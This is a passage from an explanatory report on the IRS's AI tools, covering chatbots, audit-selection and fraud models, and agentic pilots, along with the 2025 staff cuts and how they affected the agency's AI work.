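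The IRS told GAO that its own code tools would reduce its need for staff who know old programming languages and could bring modernization forward by up to several years. These benefits were still mostly hopes in June 2025, when only one of the seven modernization tools was in operation.

Some of the IRS's AI tools are internal chatbots that answer employees' questions using material on the subject. Two cover IT problems, one covers employment benefits, and one explains cryptocurrency transactions to criminal investigators. NTU also describes a chatbot for the Internal Revenue Manual, the IRS's very long collection of policies and procedures. It could save employees a lot of searching, but they remain responsible for applying the right rule to a taxpayer's case, so a wrong answer about the manual does more harm than one about benefits.

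**Help-desk tickets.** When an IRS employee reports a computer problem, a generative model uses the ticket to summarize the incident and draft notes for the IT worker who has to fix it. It can also draft an article for staff to consult if the problem recurs. NTU lists this as a pilot, based on the June 2025 inventory. FedScoop found a generative AI program for IT tickets among the deployed tools in the January 2026 list, so the pilot has probably moved into regular use.

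**Synthetic data.** The January list also includes a deployed "synthetic data engine", which generates artificial records for testing. Testers can run them through a tax-processing system without exposing real people's data. The IRS also uses the engine to simulate fraud. Because the testers know which cases are fraudulent, they can measure how many a detection system catches and how many honest returns it flags by mistake. The test covers only the schemes they thought to simulate, so a good result is weak evidence that the system would catch a new kind of fraud.

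FedScoop describes two other deployed tools. One helps programmers write automated software tests, and the other is a machine-learning model that processes Form 990-N, a short annual notice from small tax-exempt organizations.

**Security and planning.** Some tools monitor the IRS's own staff. One tracks access to a data warehouse of sensitive taxpayer information, and its dashboard shows the risk level of each user's activity. Two others look for unusual behavior by people using IRS systems, and officials review what the software flags before deciding whether to investigate. One of the IRS's oldest AI tools predicts future staffing needs from records of past departures. Another analyzes old appeals cases, and the IRS hopes this will improve later audits and appeals.

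### Chatbots, voice bots and other taxpayer services

In June 2025 the IRS had 11 voice bots, which talk to callers, and two chatbots for the public. They made up 13 of its 24 uses of AI in taxpayer service and handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season.

According to the Treasury Department's 2023 inventory, an earlier chatbot matched a taxpayer's words to an "intent", meaning what the person probably wanted, and returned a prepared article on that subject. Typing "where is my money" or "refund status" should therefore have returned the same article. A voice bot has to convert speech into text first.

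A bot built this way can give only answers that staff have prepared, so it is predictable but not much help with an unusual problem. The taxpayer then has to act on the article or ask for an employee.

Some IRS bots also give people information about their own accounts. According to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), taxpayers can use bots to ask about refunds, balances due and payment plans. If the bots answer enough routine questions, employees will have more time for complicated ones.

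NTU gives a much higher number, counting 32 entries in GAO's published spreadsheet as chatbots for taxpayers. That cannot be right if each entry is a separate use case, because the IRS had only 24 uses in the taxpayer-services category. Adding the nine internal chatbots to the 13 public bots would still give only 22.

The remaining service tools help with particular steps in the IRS's dealings with taxpayers. One drafts plainer versions of technical tax notices, which an IRS official checks for accuracy before the agency sends them. Others analyze transcripts of calls between taxpayers and customer service staff. The identity check that the IRS buys from ID.me uses machine learning to spot forged documents.

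### From tax return to audit

Most of the IRS's compliance and fraud tools analyze large numbers of tax returns or fraud reports and give the riskiest ones a score or a recommendation. An IRS official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

The AI models that select returns for audit learn from examples, and the most useful examples are the results of earlier audits, because they show which returns were wrong. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) called for more use of these results in the models, which suggests that the IRS was not yet making full use of them.

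A simplified example shows how a score can lead to an audit. All its numbers are invented, and the IRS's actual models may work differently.

1. A self-employed taxpayer reports $120,000 in income and $95,000 in business expenses, including $40,000 for travel. These figures go into the model, together with other data the IRS holds.
2. The model compares the return with past audits. Among similar returns, 60 percent of audits led to a change in tax, and the average change was $5,000. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of $3,000, the amount the IRS could expect to gain from an audit before costs.
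3. The IRS has 10,000 returns of this type and enough staff to audit 200. The return has the 150th highest score, so it goes to an employee for review.
4. The employee sees that the taxpayer is a touring musician, for whom high travel costs are normal, and decides not to open an audit. Without such an explanation, the employee might have gone ahead.
5. If there is an audit, the taxpayer can produce receipts, and an auditor works out whether any more tax is due. The IRS can then add the result to the data it uses to train the model.

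The score is only a prediction from other people's returns and does not prove that this taxpayer owes anything. It also depends on what the IRS asks the model to predict. Compare the musician's return with another invented one:

| Return | Chance that an audit changes the tax | Average change | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musician | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Second taxpayer | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |

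The IRS should review the musician's return first if it wants to collect as much money as possible, but the second taxpayer's if it wants to avoid auditing people whose tax turns out to be correct. IRS officials told GAO that good models help with both aims, but the two aims can require reviewing different returns first.

Past audits also cover taxpayers unevenly. A model trained on them learns most about the kinds of taxpayers the IRS has audited often, and may do badly on a new tax scheme or a group that the IRS has rarely audited.

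#### Fraud detection

The IRS screens returns for identity theft and fraud in a similar way. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Bracken (2026) reported how Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity and compliance services, described the process. Machine-learning models flag returns that contain anomalies. The IRS then sorts the flagged returns into groups and compares them with other data to judge whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high.

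One deployed tool in the January 2026 list combines the output of several models, checks it against a confidence threshold, and flags possible fraud for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest taxpayers. Clifford said the IRS was "99% accurate" in stopping attempted identity theft refund fraud. Even if that is right, the figure does not measure how many legitimate returns the IRS flags.

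Two fraud tools act without an employee's prior review. GAO found that one pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft. An employee then reviews the risk factors and decides whether to release the money. The other determines whether taxpayers get relief if the IRS had flagged their accounts as at risk of identity theft.

The IRS publishes little about how particular models choose returns. *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), from the Texas society of certified public accountants (TXCPA), accepts that too much detail would help people avoid audits, but argues that the IRS should be more open. The IRS could explain what data a model uses, or how often its recommendations lead to a change in tax, without publishing the exact formula.

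### The agentic tools

The January 2026 list has two IRS entries for "agentic" AI, which carries out several steps of a task on its own instead of answering one request at a time. Both were still in pre-deployment.

#### The IaaP Accelerator

The "IRS IaaP Accelerator" checks cloud infrastructure code, the files that specify how to set up an organization's servers, networks and access rights in a cloud service. A mistake in these files can give the wrong people access to data. According to FedScoop, the tool would look for code that breaks the rules and for systems that no longer match their approved security settings.

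The design gives the software several roles, or "personas", including an architect, an engineer, a product manager and a security specialist. Each presumably examines the code from a different angle. The tool then combines system measurements with the results of its policy checks in a written report for IRS employees to review.

The inventory entry includes a promise of human accountability at every level, but it also lists "bounded decisions" among the tool's outputs, which suggests that the software could take some actions by itself within limits. The published description does not explain those limits, which matter because the tool is agentic and has access to security settings.

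FedScoop counted at least 16 IRS entries that involve IT, and only the accelerator is labeled high-impact. The label is a little surprising, because the tool does not make decisions about taxpayers. The IRS may have applied it because a security failure in its cloud systems could affect millions of people, or because OMB's examples of high-impact AI include critical infrastructure. The IRS may also have high-impact tools outside IT.

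#### Zero Paper AI Routing

"Zero Paper AI Routing for Digitalization" would sort mail from taxpayers. The IRS launched its Zero Paper Initiative in April 2025 to expand the scanning and digital processing of paper returns, but soon ran into trouble with vendors. After scanning a document, the IRS still has to work out which system should receive it.

The tool could examine each scanned document as it arrives and choose a destination, or it could generate "routing logic dictionaries", which appear to be sets of rules for other software to follow. The dictionaries would be easier to check, because employees could read and test the rules before using them on real mail. Choosing a destination for each document might work better on unusual letters, but staff would have to find the tool's mistakes afterward.

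The IRS expects the tool to reduce bottlenecks and errors, and to adapt easily when the agency adds or removes systems that receive the documents. Why the tool counts as agentic is less clear, since sorting documents into categories is a standard machine learning task that doesn't require software that plans several steps.

Better routing would not solve the initiative's other problems. Cohn (2026) reported in July, in *Problems found with security of IRS's Zero Paper Initiative*, that the initiative might be exposing taxpayer data to security vulnerabilities.

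#### A pilot for fraud cases

The next annual inventory should show whether the IRS has moved either tool out of pre-deployment. Clifford said in November 2026 that the agency was piloting another agentic tool, for the work that follows a fraud alert.

When the IRS suspects fraud, it may write to the taxpayer, who can reply with many pages. The new tool would organize the correspondence, read and summarize the reply, and build a case file. An employee would take over once the case was ready for a decision. Bracken reported that the IRS had no date for deploying the tool but planned to extend it to other parts of the agency if the tests went well.

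Clifford said "making judgments" would remain a human job. The tool could still influence those judgments, because an employee who relies on its summary may never see a document the summary left out. The IRS can reduce that risk by having employees check the original pages, but more checking means the tool saves less time.

### How much of the IRS's AI is for enforcement?

NTU wrote that the IRS's AI uses "focus overwhelmingly on enforcement of the tax code". FedScoop searched for "collections" and "enforcement" and found nothing, which could suggest otherwise.

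GAO's categories do not support NTU's claim. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 of the 126 uses in June 2025, or 34 percent, and for about the same share of tools in operation (18 of 49). Four efficiency tools also prioritize work, and some of them look for risky tax returns. Including all four raises the total to 47 of the 126 uses, or 37 percent.

Withheld entries cannot make up the difference, because the internal inventory already includes them. Tools the IRS never recorded could raise the total, but probably not by enough. The Criminal Investigation unit planned to submit seven more uses. If all seven are for enforcement, the enforcement share rises to 54 of 133, or 41 percent.

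NTU's own examples are also evidence against its claim. The six tools it describes in most detail convert old code, search the staff manual, handle IT tickets, rewrite notices, check identities and answer taxpayers' questions. Its count of 32 taxpayer chatbots, if correct, would be more than half of the 57 uses in GAO's spreadsheet. NTU may have meant mainly that the IRS uses more AI for enforcement than other agencies do. That is plausible, since few agencies audit taxpayers, but it is a much weaker claim.

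FedScoop's search, by contrast, makes enforcement look rarer than it is, because the public list omits sensitive entries and two search terms cannot catch every enforcement tool that remains. FedScoop found two deployed tools in the January list that help fight fraud, but neither turned up in its search. In an earlier article, FedScoop described IRS tools for "flagging potentially audit-worthy returns", a phrase that contains neither search term.

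Even when the words "collections" and "enforcement" appear, they do not reliably indicate that a tool is used for enforcement. In the IRS's 2024 list, both appeared in the names or descriptions of a "collections chatbot" and a tool for transcribing "law enforcement recordings". The transcription tool may help investigators, but it does not select whom to investigate.

An audit determines how much a taxpayer owes, and collection is the separate job of getting the taxpayer to pay. FedScoop looked for collection tools because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in May 2025 that AI would "enhance collections". Some of the IRS's bots may already help collections a little by telling people what they owe and how to pay in installments, but the IRS can classify such a bot as a taxpayer service.

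## How many people did the IRS lose, and was AI meant to replace them?

The IRS had about 103,000 employees in January 2025 and about 74,000 a year later. Most of those who left had accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. The offers were part of a drive to shrink the whole federal workforce, and there is little sign that anyone designed them around what AI could do at the IRS. Officials said AI would help a smaller agency keep up, but they made that case most directly in 2026, after the staff had left.

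### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of the loss range from 20 percent to nearly a third, mostly because they cover different periods and define a departure differently.

The 25 percent figure comes from TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2025), which shows the number of IRS employees falling from about 103,000 to about 77,000 between January and May 2025. But TIGTA subtracted everyone who had agreed to leave, and many of them stayed on the payroll until September 30. Some employees who worked on the filing season could not begin their paid leave until the end of June. TIGTA also subtracted 294 people who had received layoff notices, although a court had stopped the IRS from dismissing them.

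The IRS workforce fell from 102,113 to 75,702 in a year, or 26 percent, according to a count by the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, that Newsday reported in June 2025. Collins heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress.

TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) extended the count to January 10, 2026. By then 31,273 people had left or agreed to leave, about 30 percent of the workforce. *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) called this "nearly a third". The IRS had also hired about 2,000 people, so the net loss was 28 percent. The news site NOTUS used a similar figure of 28,000 people, or 27 percent.

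The lowest figure comes from GAO, which wrote in a March 2026 blog post that the IRS lost about 20 percent of its staff in 2025. GAO did not explain how it calculated that number, and the other counts are better documented.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 2025 | Staff lost, with no further definition |
| 25% | January to May 2025 | People who had left, agreed to leave or received layoff notices |
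| 26% | About a year to June 2025 | Change in the number of employees |
| 28% | January 2025 to January 2026 | Departures minus new hires |
| 30% | January 2025 to January 2026 | Departures only |

The 28 percent figure best measures how much the IRS shrank, but the 30 percent figure better shows how much experience it lost, because a new hire lacks the experience of someone who has done the job for 20 years.

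### How they left

An employee who took a deferred resignation agreed to leave by a set date and kept full pay and benefits until then, usually without having to work. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal personnel policy, announced the first offer in January 2025. That offer was closely associated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. The Treasury and the IRS made a second offer in April. The two programs account for 69 percent of the departures TIGTA counted.

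| Way of leaving | By May 2025 | By January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury deferred resignation | 17,071 | 17,115 |
| Government-wide deferred resignation | 4,575 | 4,528 |
| Buyout of up to $25,000 | 776 | 1,622 |
| Other resignations, retirements and dismissals | 3,093 | 8,004 |

The deferred resignations hardly changed after May. Most of the later departures fall in the last row, which grew by about 4,900.

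Retirements are spread across the table because employees could combine early retirement with the Treasury offer or a buyout. Older employees were more likely to leave. The IRS lost 13,713 people aged 55 or over, 40 percent of its staff in that age group. It also lost 43 percent of its employees under 25, though there were far fewer of them.

The dismissals of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection, drew the most attention. In February and March 2025 the IRS sent termination notices to 7,315 of them. Two federal courts ordered agencies to reinstate such employees, but higher courts paused those rulings. In May the leaders of the IRS and the Treasury decided to bring back everyone who had not already resigned or accepted an offer to leave. By January 2026, 4,419 of the 7,315 had left, most of them with a separation incentive. The other 2,896 had returned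 or were returning.

Formal layoffs accounted for almost none of the IRS's staff losses. The IRS sent layoff notices to 294 people in April 2025 and to another 1,313 during the fall shutdown, including 489 in IT, but cancelled both rounds because of court orders. FedScoop reported in July 2025 that the IRS had terminated nearly 300 people through layoffs, but TIGTA found that none of them had lost their jobs that way.

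Most departures were therefore formally voluntary, but the IRS made its offers while employees were expecting layoffs, and TIGTA describes the offers as a way to avoid them. Some people who would have preferred to stay probably decided that leaving with pay was safer.

### Auditors, examiners and IT staff

By May 2025 the IRS had lost 3,070 revenue agents, who audit the financial records of people and businesses, and 4,180 tax examiners, who review and process returns. Both jobs are central to tax administration, and the losses in both continued through the rest of the year.

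| Group | Loss by May 2025 | Loss by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue agents | 26% | 33% |
| Tax examiners | 27% | 32% |
| IT | 23% of IT management jobs | 29% of the IT department |

The two IT figures cover different groups, so they do not show how fast the losses grew. The IT department lost 2,497 people by January 2026. The IRS also moved 1,143 IT employees to the chief operating officer's staff, and FedScoop counted both groups when it reported that more than two in five IT employees had left or been reassigned. The 29 percent figure is a better measure of how many IT employees the IRS lost, because the reassigned employees still worked there.

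About a third of the departures by May came from the office that deals with small businesses and self-employed people, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Examiners and Agents Slammed in Staffing Cuts, Watchdog Says* (2025). The unit that answers taxpayers and processes their returns lost 11,330 people over the full year. In addition, 142 senior executives, roughly 46 percent of the total, left or agreed to leave. The IRS had seven commissioners in 2025.

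### Hiring people back

The IRS began to rehire in 2025. It invited 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignations to return, and 422 had accepted by January 2026. From September 2025 it also filled 2,287 jobs in taxpayer services, nearly all of them answering phones. But 590 of those jobs went to existing IRS employees, so this hiring added only about 1,700 people.

That was not enough for the 2026 filing season. In February the IRS ordered 1,173 employees from other units to work in taxpayer services for 120 days, and it later extended most of these assignments by another 120. More than half of them held senior grades and kept their salaries while doing far more junior work. Newhouse (2026) reported in *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season* that the agency had missed its recruitment targets.

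A federal hiring freeze had slowed recruitment. *IRS Agrees to Lift Hiring Freeze for Taxpayer Services*, from Senator Raphael Warnock's office, describes a letter in which IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told Warnock that the agency was carrying out an approved hiring plan. Bisignano joined the IRS in October 2025 and also runs the Social Security Administration. The IRS later got special authority to skip some of the usual federal hiring steps through September 2026.

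By October 2026 the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had barely changed, according to Heckman (2026) in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. Departures must have offset most of the hiring. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'It’s hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was'* that the IRS expected to end the year with 74,000 employees, about as many as at the end of 2025.

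### Is the IRS back to a normal size?

TIGTA has described the reduced workforce as "consistent with historical staffing" levels, but it also warned that the cuts happened rapidly and that the IRS lost many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

The comparison with earlier years is misleading for some parts of the agency but not others. The IRS's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* gives staffing in full-time equivalents. Two seasonal employees who each work full-time for six months count as one full-time equivalent, so these numbers are lower than the headcount.

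| Activity | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | Change, 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer services | 32,025 | 39,012 | 31,058 | −3% |
| Enforcement | 35,492 | 43,479 | 29,718 | −16% |
| Technology and operations support | 11,867 | 13,919 | 9,550 | −20% |
| Total | 79,384 | 96,410 | 70,326 | −11% |

The 2025 total is high even though the cuts had begun, probably because the IRS was still paying most of the people on deferred resignation when the fiscal year ended on September 30.

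Taxpayer services are close to their 2021 size, but enforcement and technology are well below it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the IRS's audit and collection staff rose from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later. By January 2026 the number had fallen to 17,517, so the IRS had lost more of these staff than it had gained in the expansion.

The IRS plans to shrink further in fiscal 2027, by about 1,800 staff-years, or less than 3 percent, across all funding sources. The larger figure in the title of Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026) covers only jobs funded by the annual budget. The budget request would cut 4,875 of those staff-years and add 1,132 for customer service. But the IRS also wants to pay for thousands of jobs out of the fees it charges for certain services.

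### The money behind the expansion

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS about $79.4 billion on top of its annual budget, to spend through fiscal 2031. Congress then rescinded $1.4 billion in 2023 and $20.2 billion in March 2024, blocked another $20.2 billion that September, and rescinded about $11.7 billion more in February 2026, leaving about $25.9 billion.

The $25.9 billion is the total that the IRS may use over the life of the program. The agency had committed about $15.7 billion of it by the end of fiscal 2025, which left roughly $10 billion. It expects the rest to run out in fiscal 2028.

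Nearly $42 billion of the reductions came from enforcement, which kept less than a tenth of its original funding. Congress did not cut the separate $4.75 billion fund for modernizing business systems. The IRS still cut about $2 billion from its planned technology spending in fiscal 2025, mainly by renegotiating contracts and reducing software licenses.

The temporary money paid for about 24,000 staff-years in fiscal 2025, roughly a quarter of the IRS's total. The agency plans to pay for only about 7,600 that way in 2026 and 1,700 in 2027. Unless Congress had raised the annual budget, the IRS would eventually have had to shrink with or without AI, but it didn't have to do so within a few months.

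AI was a small expense compared with staff pay. GAO reports that the two units most involved in AI estimated their AI costs at over $58 million in fiscal 2024, excluding some staff and maintenance costs. The IRS's annual budget for fiscal 2025 included about $9.2 billion for pay and benefits.

### What officials said AI was for

In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended a proposed cut of about $2.5 billion to the IRS budget before a House appropriations subcommittee. Democrats argued that the cuts would hurt tax collection. The Star's *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025) quotes his reply: "through this AI boom, that we can use that to enhance collections". He also said it takes years to train staff for high-end audits.

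Bessent's point about training is a reasonable argument against expecting quick results from new auditors. It is also a reason to keep experienced auditors, but the IRS was losing a third of its revenue agents.

Representative Steny Hoyer, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether any study showed that further cuts would not "sabotage collections". According to Thomson Reuters, whose account mentions no study, Bessent answered that collections would remain a priority and brought up AI again. Government Executive's *Some Republicans question Trump’s IRS budget cuts* (2025) reported that some Republicans were skeptical too.

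In August 2025, the Treasury issued an order on AI tools to its IT organizations, with a title that called "reflexive" use of AI "a baseline expectation." GAO describes the order as an instruction about how IT staff should work and does not mention any staffing targets in it.

The Treasury's September 2025 AI strategy presents AI as support for employees. Malik (2025), in *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, writes that AI improves the ability of a "capable and professional workforce" to detect financial crime and serve taxpayers. In the strategy, the Treasury promises to reduce manual work, train existing staff and recruit AI specialists, and never proposes replacing employees. Less manual work could still let an agency manage with fewer people, so the strategy is compatible with either supporting employees or replacing them.

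In April 2026, the IRS explicitly linked technology to a smaller workforce, stating in its budget request that without modernization it would be "unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount", as Government Executive reported. But Bisignano said in an interview quoted by Government Executive (2026) that there was "no staffing shortage here" and that 75,000 people was a lot to run an organization. In Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns*, he said he had always raised productivity and quality "through technology".

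In October 2026, Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS", which Heckman described as an effort to get more out of the agency's workforce. By then the IRS had been hiring for most of a year.

The budget request shows that the IRS did not expect technology to do all the work. The agency asked for $94 million and 1,132 staff-years to maintain customer service under the 2025 tax law, and warned of longer phone waits if Congress did not provide full funding.

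### The critics

Douglas O'Donnell worked at the IRS from 1986 to 2025 and was its acting commissioner when the cuts began. He told Rogelberg that he could not be sure what DOGE had wanted to achieve, because it had published no strategy, but that it seemed to be cutting enforcement and technology while trying to protect services. The staffing figures fit that description fairly well.

O'Donnell does not blame the Trump administration for all of the IRS's problems. He said that governments of both parties had invested too little in the agency for years, and that it was behind other countries in modernizing. He agrees that technology should eventually let the IRS operate with fewer people, but he objects to cutting staff early, because an agency first needs extra workers to build and introduce automation. Early cuts therefore make the later savings harder to reach. In his view, the modernization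 that began in 2022 went into reverse.

The IRS replied that it had delivered a successful 2026 filing season, with average refunds 11 percent higher than the year before. Larger refunds are weak evidence about staffing, because the new tax cuts would have raised them anyway. The agency's processing of returns is more relevant to staffing, but O'Donnell was mainly worried about damage that would appear years later.

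Danny Werfel, who led the IRS under President Biden, told NOTUS that the effects of staff cuts are "often invisible to taxpayers — until they need help". The Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?* said in 2025 that the administration wanted a modern IRS but had not made clear how it would build one.

### Did AI cause the cuts?

People who connect the IRS's AI with its staff cuts may mean that AI caused the cuts, that officials presented AI as a way to make up for them, or that AI took over the work of the employees who left. Each claim needs different evidence, and the case for the first is the weakest.

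The timing of the IRS's AI projects doesn't fit the idea that they were meant to replace the staff it lost. The IRS began 84 AI uses between June 2022 and June 2025, and 76 of them started before 2025, according to GAO. The agency was growing for most of that time. Its staffing rose from about 79,700 staff-years in fiscal 2022 to about 91,200 in fiscal 2024, as it used its new money both to hire people and to build AI.

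Most of the AI uses in the June 2025 inventory were still unfinished, and by then more than 21,000 IRS employees had taken deferred resignations. The Treasury's AI strategy and its order to its IT units both came later.

The way people left is further evidence that AI was not meant to replace them. A plan to replace workers with AI would normally start with the jobs that AI could do, whereas the IRS made broad offers and relied on employees to volunteer. It did have some control over who left, since by May it had approved 17,071 of the 23,409 requests to take the Treasury's offer, but TIGTA does not report that AI played any part in those approvals. The IRS also lost many of the people who built and oversaw its AI, whom it would have had good reason to keep if it had been planning to automate.

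Bessent's confidence in AI may still have had a weaker influence, by making the cuts seem less risky to him or easier to defend in Congress.

#### AI as a remedy

The evidence that officials offered AI as a remedy is much stronger. Bessent's testimony suggests it, and the 2026 budget request nearly states it, though about modernization in general. The IRS's Zero Paper scanning initiative is a specific example. Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* reports that, according to TIGTA, the initiative was supposed to make up for some of the staffing losses before the 2026 filing season but was already running late. Scanning does not necessarily involve AI, but the AI tool for routing scanned mail in the January 2026 inventory would support the same effort.

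Some other tools in that inventory may also be responses to the cuts, since the IRS probably started some of them after June 2025. The inventory has no question about why an agency began a project, so it is hard to tell how many.

#### AI doing the work of people who left

It is much harder to establish that AI did the work of departed staff, because the IRS has not measured this. GAO found that the agency collected technical performance data on its AI models but did not measure results such as staff time saved.

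Use of the IRS's voice bots and chatbots rose from over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025. The bots worked alongside most of the employees who answered taxpayers, who were still at work that spring because the IRS had exempted critical filing-season jobs from the early departures. The session counts also don't show how many problems were solved, since a taxpayer may give up or call again.

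In 2026, after many of those employees had left, the IRS filled the gaps largely by reassigning more than a thousand staff and hiring thousands more. AI may still have reduced the number of people it needed. But for some work, the AI tools depend on the staff who left. An official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy one model for ranking tax returns because it might not have enough auditors to act on the results.

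## What did the cuts do to the IRS's own AI work?

The 2025 staff cuts removed many of the people who built, bought and supervised the IRS's AI, and the agency paused or dropped some projects as a result. Most of the evidence comes from GAO's March 2026 audit, which relies heavily on interviews with officials in the units most involved. The officials described what their units had lost and what they feared would follow. GAO did not measure how much the work slowed.

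### Which units lost people

| Unit | Its part in the IRS's AI work | Loss in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RAAS | Builds models and helps other units use AI | 63 people who worked on AI, by May |
| AI governance team | Keeps the inventory and guides projects through the rules | Over three-quarters of its staff |
| Chief technology officer's AI team | Tries out ideas that the whole agency could use | Half its staff, by May |
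| Procurement office | Buys AI tools and contractors' services | Over 40% of its staff, in May and June |

The governance team is part of RAAS, so some of its losses are probably among the 63. Its figure also includes contractors.

RAAS had 620 employees in January 2025, so the 63 made up about 10 percent of its staff. That percentage probably understates the damage to AI work, because all 63 came from the four RAAS divisions that work on AI, while the 620 include employees of two other divisions. Some of the 63, though, had spent only part of their time on AI. Most of the 63 had designed, developed or overseen AI projects, and more than a dozen had supported research into new methods, tools and computing equipment.

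Officials told GAO that the IRS had dismissed experts with substantial AI education and experience because they were on probation. The IRS had stepped up its hiring of data scientists in fall 2024, and anyone who joined then would probably still have been on probation when the dismissals began in February 2025. The IRS later rehired some of the experts, but others had found jobs elsewhere. RAAS, the IRS's research and analytics office, also moved many of the returning employees to other work to cover for colleagues who had left.

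The IRS lost senior people too. It put the chief of AI in its IT department on administrative leave in March 2025, and three RAAS directors whose groups supported AI across the agency had resigned by May. Officials in both units said that as a result, the IRS had lost knowledge of where AI could help it and what the drawbacks might be.

Staff losses left the governance team with so few people that it suspended its inventory checks and struggled to keep up with employees' proposals for new uses of AI. Employees can submit these proposals through the Enterprise AI Front Door, an internal website that the team runs. The team assesses each idea and looks for existing tools that could do the job.

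In January 2025 the chief technology officer's team supported 11 AI proofs of concept, which are trials to show that an idea works. They included tools that generate computer code. By May half the team had left, and the IRS had not renewed two contracts that supplied extra people. The chief technology officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the 11 projects.

The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the technology chief had suspended the projects themselves. GAO's narrower wording leaves open the possibility that another unit continued a project after the team withdrew. But by February 2026 the IRS had disbanded the team and spread its resources across the IT department, and GAO does not report that any of the ten projects restarted.

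Many employees left at short notice, which made it harder for the remaining staff to tell whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. Updates the IRS sent to GAO in August 2025 and February 2026 show that it had paused or cancelled some of the AI uses that were active in June.

### Buying AI became harder

Outside companies were involved in 101 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses in June 2025, or about 80 percent. Contractors had developed 66 of the 101, 25 were ready-made commercial products, and IRS staff and contractors had built the other 10 together. The IRS had developed the remaining 25 uses itself. Losing procurement staff could therefore delay most of the agency's AI, even where the technical team was intact. Procurement officials warned of significant delays in signing, changing and renewing contracts, including some for essential programs.

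From February to June 2025, the Treasury and DOGE repeatedly asked IRS officials to justify individual contracts, which added to the staff's work just as employees were leaving. The questions varied, and RAAS officials found some of them hard to answer because the procurement employees who knew the technical details had left.

On May 2, 2025, the Treasury also issued two new purchasing policies. One required Treasury Secretary-level approval for every new contract, purchase order or other commitment of money. Officials in RAAS and IT said this made them unsure whether they could keep developing and deploying AI. For example, they had to justify a contract for software licenses that support an IRS data warehouse and several AI uses. They got it renewed for only six months at a time, and RAAS has to justify it again each time.

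#### The case for ready-made tools

The other policy favored commercial products and required officials to justify any non-commercial purchase in writing. The Treasury's chief information officer, who also served as DOGE's official at the IRS, told GAO that he wanted the IRS to use more commercial AI that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had certified as secure. He argued that these tools cost less than AI models built in-house or by a contractor.

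His argument is plausible for common office tasks. A vendor can spread its development costs over many customers. A finished product also needs fewer specialists to maintain it, which suits an agency that has just lost many of its own. RAAS officials agreed that some commercial tools made sense if the IRS had the right controls.

The argument is weaker for work that only a tax agency does. A model for choosing returns to audit has to be trained on confidential tax returns and past audits, so the IRS is unlikely to find a good one ready-made. The security certification does not test whether a tool answers tax questions correctly. GAO reports no figures from the chief information officer to support his claim about cost.

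#### The cancelled translation tool

The IRS had two AI translation tools in its inventory and cancelled the contract for one. The officials responsible for that tool said nobody had consulted them. Employees who used it said it had let them improve the glossary of tax terms that the AI drew on. The glossary matters because a translation that confuses "credit" with "deduction", for example, could mislead a taxpayer about what they owe.

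The IRS's IT staff had already been working to give the tool it cancelled the features that gave the remaining, similar tool some technical advantages. Dropping one of two similar tools can be sensible, but nobody asked the officials in charge, who could have pointed out that this work was under way.

### How fewer audits weaken the IRS's models

The loss of auditors could also harm the AI that chooses returns for audit. IRS officials explained the problem to GAO, and it works roughly like this:

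1. With fewer enforcement staff, the IRS completes fewer audits.
2. The IRS usually cannot tell whether a return was wrong without auditing it, so fewer audits mean fewer known outcomes.
3. The IRS needs these outcomes both to train its models and to test whether their predictions are right. With too few, it can't reliably train a new model or update an old one.
4. When tax law changes, people may start making different mistakes or trying different schemes. Older audits say little about these, so the IRS needs new audits to update the model.
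5. A model that is out of date sends auditors to more returns that turn out to be correct, which wastes their time and brings in less money.

How much this matters depends on the type of return. Suppose that 60 percent of audits of some type lead to a change in tax. If the audited returns were a random sample, the margin of error for that estimate would be about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of audits. The table uses invented numbers to show how the margin changes if the IRS does a third fewer audits.

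| Type of return | Audits before | Margin of error | Audits after | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | ±3 points | 667 | ±4 points |
| Rare | 30 | ±18 points | 20 | ±21 points |

The loss of data hardly matters for the common type, but it makes the already poor estimate for the rare type a little worse. A new deduction is the hardest case, because the IRS starts with no audits of it and needs auditors to produce the first results. Congress passed a major tax law in 2025, so the IRS may already face this problem.

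The officials were making predictions, and GAO does not report that any model has become less accurate. But the shortage had already stopped at least one test. In May 2025 a RAAS official said the team could not validate a new AI use because the IRS didn't have enough staff to collect the audit results needed for the test. Even a model that works well may be of no use without auditors, which is why the IRS may never deploy the one for ranking returns.

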